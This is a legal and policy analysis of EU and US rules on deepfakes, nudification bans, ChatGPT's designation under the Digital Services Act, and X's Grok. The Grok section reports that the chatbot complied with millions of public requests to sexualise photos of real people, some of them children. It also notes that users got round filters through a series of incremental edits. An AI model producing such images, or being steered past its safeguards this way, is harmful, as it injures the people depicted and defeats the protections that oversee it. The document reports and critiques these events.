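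Whether content counts as a deepfake depends on how it would appear to its foreseeable audience in the place where they see it, not on whether the deployer intends to deceive anyone. This test is stricter than the one for whether a chatbot is obviously an AI, which considers an average member of the audience. Content may count as a deepfake even if it would deceive only part of the audience, such as children or people who know little about AI. The deployer does not have to consider people who see the content only because others spread it beyond its intended channels.

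Minor edits do not turn a real photo into a deepfake. Without adding a label, a hotel could probably use AI to correct the colours in a photo or remove a passer-by, but not to enlarge the swimming pool. The limits are stricter for press photos because readers rely on the background as evidence of what happened.

### Labels, satire and published text

The label must be noticeable without a special tool by the time a person first sees or hears the content. In a video, it should appear at the start, and again later if people are likely to join partway through.

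Deployers have a lighter duty when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. They must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This could apply to a film with a digitally de-aged actor, or a picture that mocks a politician's decisions. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so the audience must be able to recognise what kind of work it is. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling duty applies.

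So a satirical magazine could probably use the lighter form of disclosure for a picture of the mayor fishing in a giant pothole. But it would need an ordinary label on a picture of the mayor accepting an envelope of cash, if nothing in the picture or its setting suggested a joke.

Text cannot be a deepfake, because the definition covers only images, audio and video. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for AI text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Text counts as published if it is available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers. In the trip example, the assistant's summary of articles about the town needs no label, because only the user sees it. If a newspaper put an AI summary of a town council decision on its website, the rule would apply, even if the summary was accurate and nobody mistook it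 for human work.

The newspaper can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

Deepfakes have no equivalent exception. A newspaper could publish a reviewed AI article without a label but would have to label a realistic AI picture beside it. The rules differ because an editor can check whether an article is true, but checking can't make an invented photo a record of something that happened.

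The text rule also fits awkwardly with the marking duty. A translation needs no machine-readable mark, yet the guidelines list AI-supported translations among the texts that can go without a label because a person has reviewed them. This implies that an unreviewed translation of a political article may need a visible label, even though the provider did not have to mark it.

### When a private person posts a deepfake

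If the traveller posts the festival picture on a social network for fun, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to label it, because private users are exempt and the social network, as a host, isn't a deployer. The provider only has to add a machine-readable mark. If the traveller posts the same picture on a travel blog that earns a regular income, they are a deployer and must label it.

Other laws still apply to the private post. The mayor may be able to rely on national laws that protect a person's image and voice, or on defamation law if the picture is damaging. The picture is also personal data. The GDPR exempts household activities, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that such an exemption does not cover publishing personal data on the internet for anyone to see. The traveller may therefore need a legal basis under the GDPR, despite having no duty under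 the AI Act. Copyright and trademark law may apply if the picture includes someone's artwork or logo.

If the picture is illegal, labelling it does not make it legal, and the network must deal with reports about it under the Digital Services Act. A broadcaster that shows the picture may have to label it under media rules, even though the broadcaster, like the network, is not a deployer.

These laws mainly protect the person shown in a picture, while a label protects the people who see it. If a traveller posted a convincing fake picture of a beach in a town that has none, visitors might waste a journey, but the picture would not show anyone who could complain.

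### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

Disclosure does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, and the EU has banned some AI systems that make such images. The EU's July 2026 amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Both apply from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

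| | Intimate images | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system produces | Realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Material that EU criminal law defines as child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material |
| Does consent matter? | Yes; it must be explicit, informed and freely given for that specific material | No |
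| Main limits | Excludes cartoons, unidentifiable people and edits that do not increase exposure or change the sexual activity | Excludes lawful uses under national law, such as police work and safety testing |

The prohibitions cover selling, supplying or using such a system, and they extend beyond purpose-built "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nude ones. The provider of a general image generator may still let it depict people but needs reasonable safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

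A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Producing the material by accident does not break the ban, and neither does using a poorly protected system for something lawful.

Private users again seem to fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, still contains the exclusion for personal use. The ban on use therefore does not appear to apply to someone who makes a nude image of a colleague for private reasons. It does apply to the provider of the app, and the user may face prosecution under national criminal law.

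Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark or label content. On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too soon to judge the ban.

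EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions into a bill about simplification when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing banned practices. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. The first objection concerns procedure and does not show that the ban is badly drafted. The second identifies a real limit, because a ban on the EU market does not protect people elsewhere.

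### Three kinds of US state law

US states have generally passed laws against separate harms instead of adopting one duty for all deepfakes. The main types cover elections and intimate images, as two Minnesota laws do, and people's voices and likenesses, which Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects, partly in response to AI copies of singers.

| | Elections (Minnesota) | Intimate images (Minnesota) | Commercial likeness (Tennessee) |
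|---|---|---|---|
| What the law targets | Spreading a deepfake in order to injure a candidate or influence an election | Enabling users to create nude images of real people | Using someone's name, photo, voice or likeness without permission |
| Who is mainly responsible | Whoever spreads it | The company that offers the technology | Whoever uses or publishes it, and suppliers of tools made mainly for unauthorised copies |
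| Does intent matter? | Yes | The company can be liable for what its users make | A publisher must know that the person did not authorise the use |

Minnesota's election law applies within 90 days of a party's nominating convention or during the voting period, according to FindLaw. If the traveller posted the festival picture as a joke during that period, the law would cover it only if they also intended to harm the mayor's campaign or affect the vote. In the EU, the picture would be a deepfake whatever the traveller intended, but the traveller would not have to label it.

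The laws also differ in how they treat general assistants. Tennessee makes a supplier liable for a tool only if the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce unauthorised copies. The supplier of an assistant that can imitate a singer among many other things would probably not be liable, though a user who published the imitation might be. xAI, whose assistant Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, could not confidently rely on any such protection in Minnesota's law on intimate images. It told a court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images on request.

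### How courts have ruled

California passed two election laws in 2024, and both failed in the same federal court. The first, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove "materially deceptive content" about candidates and election officials, as Courthouse News reported. X, Rumble (a video platform) and others challenged it, and Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

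The judge did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech, because California agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). California appealed in September 2025, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from lawyers for Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan".

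The other law, AB 2839, restricted people who distributed deceptive election content, starting 120 days before an election. The judge did rule on free speech in this case, finding that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025) and that it targeted protected speech. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, The Washington Times (2025) reported, but held that the state could not address those risks through censorship.

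Together, the rulings leave states few easy options. A law that requires platforms to remove users' fakes may conflict with Section 230, and one that punishes the people who post them must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects much false and satirical political speech. Neither ruling binds courts in other states.

Minnesota's election law has survived so far, mainly because one challenger lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, and the other sued late. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked for an order suspending the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused in January 2025, finding that only Franson had standing and that she had not shown she would suffer irreparable harm without the order. An appeals court agreed, citing her 16-month delay, according to *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake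 Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

X brought its own challenge to the law. The court paused its constitutional claims during Franson's appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 the judge ruled that X lacked standing for that claim. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes to affect an election, and X had not shown that it ever did so with that intent, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. None of these rulings decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

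The intent requirement thus protects Minnesota's law from a challenge by X, but it also means the law may do little about platforms. A company that lets users post whatever they like, without caring who wins, does not seem to break the law.

Minnesota can also enforce its law on intimate images, and seek fines of $500,000 per violation, while a lawsuit continues. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to one, and it took effect on 1 August 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on free speech grounds shortly before that date. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, citing the financial and psychological harm to victims and the company's delay in suing, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported.

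The judge called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. Minnesota wants the case dismissed, arguing that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf and has no relevant free speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

### Whether it matters that AI made the fake

Article 50(4) applies only if AI generated or altered the content. If a skilled editor produced the festival picture by hand, it would mislead people just as well, but the AI Act would not require anyone to label it.

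Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act describes deceptive content in almost the same words as the AI Act's definition, but also covers content made without AI. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections. The article's listed measures include labelling deceptive images, audio and video prominently and giving users an easy way to indicate such content themselves.

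| Picture of the mayor | Deepfake under the AI Act? | Within Article 35(1)(k)? |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated it | Yes | Yes |
| Someone made it by hand with ordinary editing software | No | Yes |
| A real, unaltered photo with a false date in the caption | No | No |

Article 35(1)(k) can therefore fill part of the gap left by the traveller's private post. A very large platform could label the festival picture, but the article does not guarantee a label, because a platform may reduce the risk in other ways and smaller platforms have no duty under it. If a platform offers a labelling tool, professional deployers can use it to meet their duty under Article 50(4).

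The main advantage of a rule about AI is that it can apply first to the company that makes the tool, which can add marks and refuse requests before anyone sees a picture. AI also lets people with no editing skills make convincing fakes in seconds, which is a reason to impose special duties. But authorities may be unable to prove that AI made a picture once its marks are gone, and readers may wrongly assume that an unlabelled picture is real. Telling which edits used AI will also become harder as ordinary photo editors add generative features.

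A rule about effects applies regardless of which tool someone used. Tennessee's law protects a singer's voice whether a computer or a human impersonator copies it, and California's election laws covered digitally altered media whether or not AI was involved. But someone still has to judge each case. Deciding whether a singer gave permission is manageable, but judging whether a political joke misleads people or harms a candidate is much harder, because people often disagree about what a picture means.

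## Whether a chatbot is a search engine, a host or neither

The Digital Services Act's list of measures against deceptive images applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, so it matters whether a chatbot can be either. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and its drafters did not design any of its categories for services that compose their own answers.

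### Services that carry other people's content

The Act regulates three kinds of intermediary services, which transmit or store information that their users supply. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, only transmits information. A caching service stores it briefly to make transmission more efficient. A hosting service stores information that a user provided, at that user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public, as a social network does.

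An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and returns results in any format. The Act describes it as an intermediary service but does not specify which of the three kinds it is. According to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), the Council of member state governments wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same protection from liability as caching services, but the final Act did neither.

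All of these categories describe services that handle content supplied by others. A photo-sharing site does not create its users' photos and cannot check each one in advance, so the Act limits its liability for them. The site must stay neutral to keep this protection. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that eBay could lose its protection by helping sellers promote their offers. A chatbot goes much further, because its own model writes the answer.

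### Answers, shared chats and web search

A chatbot can belong to different categories for different features. The table applies the definitions to each part of a typical assistant.

| Part of the chatbot | Hosting service? | Online platform? | Online search engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer written without a web search | No, the model supplies it | No | Disputed |
| An answer based on a web search | No, the model supplies it | No | Probably |
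| A user's saved prompts | Arguably | No, they are private | No |
| A chat that a user shares by link | Probably | Probably not | No |
| A customised chatbot that a user publishes in a directory | Yes | Yes | No |

The hosting category most clearly fails to fit a chatbot's answers, because the model produces the text, even though a user requests it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer made this point in 2023, as Lorente and Gardhouse report.

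Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a host for the prompts. The user writes them and implicitly asks OpenAI to store them, because people expect to return to old conversations. The argument is plausible for saved chats but weaker for temporary ones, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user has chosen not to save them.

When someone shares a chat by link, they ask the company to store it. But to count as an online platform, a service must make information easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that a link does not do this if the chat does not appear in a public directory or feed. Meta's AI app comes closer, because it has shown users' conversations in a public feed. In both cases, the model wrote part of the conversation. A court might not extend a host's protection to text that the host's own model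 wrote, even if the company argues that the user supplied the whole chat by choosing to share it.

ChatGPT's clearest platform feature is the custom GPT, a version of the chatbot that a paying user sets up with their own instructions and documents. Users can publish these in a searchable directory. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people in the EU use them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the feature would reach the threshold for a very large platform.

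Of a chatbot's functions, web search best fits the Act's definition of a search engine. ChatGPT turns a prompt into a search, draws on outside search providers and returns a summary with links. Some websites block it, but the words "in principle" in the definition allow for that, and even Google indexes only a fraction of the web. The shop's search box discussed earlier would not be a search engine under the Act, however conversational it became, because it searches only the shop's own site.

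### The designation of ChatGPT

In April 2023, a European Commission official said that future AI law was more likely than the Digital Services Act to cover systems such as ChatGPT, but that the Act would apply to them when they were combined with a very large platform or search engine (Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*). In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over six months, above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. The Commission hoped to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but did not finish until 31 August.

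By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only other services in the category. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their counting methods.

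The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The Act has no category for hybrid services, so this description does not change ChatGPT's duties. Lorente and Gardhouse had proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, with duties that reflected both, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine.

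OpenAI already had the lighter duties that apply to all search engines. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes several of the new duties. Interviews in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) and law scholar Marco Bassini's article in Il Sole 24 Ore, *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, describe others.

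| New duty | What it could involve for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Risks to elections, children, mental health and the variety of news sources |
| Reduce those risks | Changes to the design, such as emergency measures for users in immediate danger |
| Undergo independent audits | A yearly check by an outside auditor |
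| Give researchers access to data | Publicly accessible data, and more for vetted researchers, though it is unclear whether this could include training data |
| Publish a repository of advertisements | The ads that ChatGPT began showing in Europe in August 2026 |
| Offer a recommendation option that does not use profiling | Possibly answers that ignore what the system knows about the user, if personalised answers count as recommendations |

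The assessment before launch could affect OpenAI most, because OpenAI changes its product so often. Lemoine told Jahangir that companies that do not plan for the assessment may release new features more slowly in Europe. The Commission supervises compliance with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Reports differ on when these duties begin. OpenAI has four months from the Commission's notification to comply. The Commission's release, as republished by a chamber of commerce, gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives the same month. PPC Land gives the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a same-day summary of the official statement, gives the end of November. Four months from 31 August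 end on 31 December, so the November date is probably an error, and the new duties do not yet seem to apply in early December 2026.

### Arguments over the search engine label

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, makes the fullest case for the search engine label. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue for a functional reading, based on what a service does for its users rather than the technology behind it. Since the Act allows results "in any format", a written answer can be a search result just as a list of links can. They add that ChatGPT is an intermediary because it stores users' input to improve its results, and that the Commission had already read "provider" functionally when it fined X in December 2025.

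The argument from the words "in any format" is strong, and the AI Act supports it. Recital 119, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single output. But the recital applies to chatbots as search engines only "to the extent that" they perform such searches, so it supports designating ChatGPT's search function better than it supports designating ChatGPT as a whole.

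Schaal and colleagues also argue from risk. They cite data showing that people click through to websites 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search, which threatens publishers' income. This is a good reason to want rules, but it does not show that ChatGPT is a search engine. Under the Act, a company must assess risks only after its service has been classified by type and number of users. The figure could even support the opposite conclusion, because a service whose users rarely visit the sources looks more like a publisher than a guide to other people's content.

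The best argument against classing ChatGPT as a search engine is that a search engine must be an intermediary service, and ChatGPT may not be one. The law professor Joan Barata told Jahangir that it does not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host. If it is none of these, it cannot be a search engine, even if it searches the web well. Bassini writes in Il Sole 24 Ore that an intermediary has no editorial responsibility because it is essentially neutral towards content that others produce, whereas a chatbot generates most of its output itself.

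The usual argument for treating ChatGPT as a host is that it stores prompts. That would make the category very wide, since almost any website with user accounts stores something its users typed. The argument also concerns the prompts, while most of the risks come from the answers.

A better reply is that traditional search engines don't fit the three kinds neatly either, yet the Act names them and the Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. Both now put AI-written summaries above their links, so a reading strict enough to exclude ChatGPT's web search would cast doubt on services that the Act plainly covers. Barata's objection is much stronger for the rest of ChatGPT. He pointed out that only some of its features are search, and would distinguish help with searching from elaborate answers, even ones that began with a search. That distinction would be hard to apply, because the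 same answer can summarise several articles and give advice based on them.

The label may also affect liability. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield, by implying that the model's output was third-party material. This probably overstates the effect. A host's protection covers only information that users supplied, so OpenAI could claim it for the instructions in a custom GPT but not for what the model writes. The search engine label doesn't settle who is liable for a false or defamatory answer either, because the Act doesn't make clear what protection search engines have.

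### Chat that does not search

The Digital Services Act should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for. Stan takes this contrast from a Politico report, which found that the designation might leave most conversations uncovered.

The uncertainty arises because the Commission's designation refers simply to "ChatGPT", but the user figures it relied on covered only search. OpenAI had confirmed the figures' scope to Euractiv, PYMNTS reported. The rest of the service could come under the strictest duties in two ways.

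Article 34(1) requires a designated service to assess risks from its "related systems" as well as its own design. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. In its release, the European Commission also claims powers to investigate the functions behind the service and "where applicable, any related system", but it does not say whether chat is one. The case is strongest where the same model handles both search and chat. If the model tends to favour one party when it summarises search results, it will probably do so in ordinary conversation too, and an auditor could hardly examine one without the other. The case is weaker for uses such as a nightly conversation about a divorce, which has little to do with finding information.

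The other way is to designate the chat function separately, which would require it to fit a category on its own. It is not an online platform, because private conversations do not reach the public. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it could be a search engine even without web access, because the model learned from much of the internet and recalling a fact from its parameters does the same job as looking it up in an index. People do use chatbots to look up facts, but the definition requires a search of websites, and a model without a connection cannot find a page published yesterday. Their reading stretches the definition too far, because it would mean that a language model on a computer with no internet access could perform a web search.

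The Commission has previously designated services based on only some of their functions. It designated Snapchat in April 2023 for its social features, and an official told Agence Europe that the Commission did not take the messaging service into account. WhatsApp was not among the first services designated, but the Commission added it in January 2026 because 51.7 million people in the EU used Channels, which lets organisations and individuals broadcast updates to followers.

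| Service | Category | Feature that led to designation | Other main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | Very large online platform | Social network | Private messaging, not taken into account |
| WhatsApp | Very large online platform | Channels | Private messaging |
| ChatGPT | Very large online search engine | Web search | Chat without search, status unsettled |

Vermeulen and Lemoine cite Snapchat as a precedent for designating a service without separating its functions, but the official's explanation seems to support separating them. If the Commission treated ChatGPT as it treated Snapchat, the duties would apply to its search function but not to other conversations.

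The reason for excluding private messages does not apply to chatbots. Messages between friends fall outside the definition of a platform because they do not reach the public, but the Act regulates search engines even though their results are private too. A chatbot without a search function can therefore fall outside the Act only if using it does not count as a search, regardless of whether the chat is private.

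The features are also much harder to separate in ChatGPT than in WhatsApp, where users know whether they are reading a channel or writing to a friend. In ChatGPT the model usually determines whether to search, and answers with and without a search appear in the same conversation. Suppose the traveller in our example asks what to do in the small town, and the assistant searches the web. The traveller then asks which of the suggestions would suit a nervous child. The model may answer without another search, but it still relies on the pages it already found. Treating only the first answer as search would make little sense to the traveller or to an auditor.

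A strict division would also create a bad incentive. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If the duties covered only those answers, OpenAI could reduce its obligations by having the model search less often, and users would get more answers without current information or sources. The "related system" route avoids this, at least for questions about the world, without requiring the Commission to treat every conversation as a search.

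### OpenAI's position and other chatbots

OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation, though notices of new cases can take some weeks to be published. A company normally has two months and ten days to ask the EU's General Court to annul such a decision, so the deadline would have passed around 10 November if the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August. OpenAI would have found it awkward to deny that any part of ChatGPT is a search engine, because its transparency reports have treated the service as one since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

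Google has gone to court over a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies. It is contesting two EU orders under the Act that would help AI rivals such as OpenAI use its services and give competing search engines access to its search data (Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026)). Search Engine Journal reports that, under the July 2026 decision on search data, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access if they meet the Act's definition of a search engine. OpenAI may therefore benefit from being classed as a search engine under this law, even though the same label brings heavier duties under another. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the label could eventually disadvantage OpenAI under the Digital Markets Act too, if ChatGPT grew large enough for the Commission to regulate it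 as a gatekeeper.

According to Pinsent Masons, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the strictest tier. No other stand-alone chatbot is on the Commission's list of very large search engines, but the reasoning in the ChatGPT decision would apply to any assistant that searches the open web. An assistant whose search function reached 45 million monthly users in the EU could expect the same designation. A smaller one would still be a search engine, even if its provider didn't consider it one, but it would have only the general duties.

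When an assistant is part of a service that the Commission has already designated, that service's duties cover it without a separate designation. AI summaries in Google Search come under Google Search's duties, and the Commission is investigating X over its chatbot Grok on a similar basis. Under the Digital Services Act, the same model could therefore be subject to strict duties in a large search engine or social network, lighter ones in a small app with web search, and possibly none in an app that only offers chat.

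## Platform duties when the platform's own AI makes the content

The Digital Services Act rests on the assumption that users supply content and platforms carry it, but X's own chatbot, Grok, supplies some of the content on X. In December 2025 and January 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok altered the photos and posted the results publicly. Lawmakers had written separate rules for image generators, deepfakes and social networks, but a single reply from Grok could involve all three.

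### The Grok episode

xAI owns both Grok and X. People can use Grok in a private app, and since December 2024 they have also been able to mention its account under an X post and get a public reply in the same thread. Fortune (2026) traces the problem to Grok Imagine, an image generator that xAI launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. The problem grew in late December 2025, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to edit pictures that other people had posted.

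On 31 December, xAI's founder Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The people in the photos had seldom made the requests themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

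*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how, with Grok integrated into X, a user can create and publish a fake sexual image of a real person with one public request. Users previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. Legal duties followed those separate steps, with safeguards for the toolmaker and removal duties for the host, but a host has no upload to check when generating an image also publishes it.

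X limited Grok's image generation to paying users around 8 January, and a week later said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

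The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com in June 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

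### What the estimates measured

Four analyses give very different shares of sexualised images, partly because they did not count the same thing.

| Analysis | Period | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images with no filter for content; a Google model classified them, with a manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
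| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images; AI-assisted classification | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 in total |
| Conger and colleagues, for *The New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 images from 1–7 January; manual review of a selection | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
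| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok generated an image; a model and human annotators | 2.94–3.05% contained non-consensual sexualised images of real people |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, included people in swimwear, and neither it nor Bouchaud tried to establish whether the people pictured had consented. Their figures therefore include some pictures that people requested of themselves, and are not estimates of how many images were illegal. *The New York Times* counted only women, which partly explains its lower total.

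The figure for children is based on far fewer images than the figure for adults. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives 12,995 sexualised images in the Center's sample, enough for a stable percentage. The sample had only 101 images of children, so even if every classification was correct, chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

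Fontana and colleagues used the narrowest definition, counting a conversation only if the user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Their model flagged 2,643 conversations, but after human annotation the total was about 1,500, which is a reason for caution about estimates that rely more heavily on models. Most of the conversations targeted one person, and 22.7% of the targets were private individuals.

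The fall from 65% in January to 3% in March therefore overstates the improvement. AI Forensics' comparison is better evidence that the restrictions worked to some extent, because it used a similar measure before and after. The restrictions did not end the abuse, since the March figure was still 3% and Fontana and colleagues found abuse throughout the five weeks they studied. Users often produced abusive images through a series of small edits to clothing, pose or body shape, so a filter that checks each request separately may miss their combined effect.

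### What the Commission is investigating

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's health. It is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before launching Grok functions with a critical impact on those risks. ChatGPT's designation brings the same duty to submit an assessment before such launches.

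The Commission also extended its December 2023 investigation into X's recommender system, which selects the posts each user sees. The extension covers X's move to a recommender based on Grok. The same family of AI can therefore make a picture and influence how many people see it, and an assessment of only one of these functions would miss their combined effect.

By 3 December the Commission had not announced a decision. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the corporate and technical links between the companies that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it.

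X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI features can make synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce. But according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the report treats these images mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to X. That is hard to defend as an account of X's risks after X's own tool produced such images.

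The Commission's other decisions suggest that it will look closely at this omission. It faulted the shopping site Temu for relying on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service, and provisionally called Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Sarah K writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which has been in a legal dispute with Musk, but the comparison rests on the Commission's own findings.

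In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because it considered the blue checkmarks on accounts deceptive. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still contesting the fine, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the company in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). This case does not decide the Grok investigation, but it suggests that any fine over Grok would also end up in court.

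### Whether X hosts Grok's posts

A very large platform must manage the risks of its service whoever supplies the content, so the Commission does not have to decide who made Grok's pictures. It matters who made a picture when deciding liability for it, because a host is protected only for content its users supplied.

The user typically starts with an ordinary photo, and Grok adds whatever makes the result illegal. X could still argue that the user supplied the picture by choosing the photo and writing the instruction. On 3 January Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and AI Forensics notes that under xAI's terms users "own and are responsible for" Grok's outputs. A company's terms can divide responsibility between it and its customers, but they cannot make its model's output count as a customer's upload under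 the Act.

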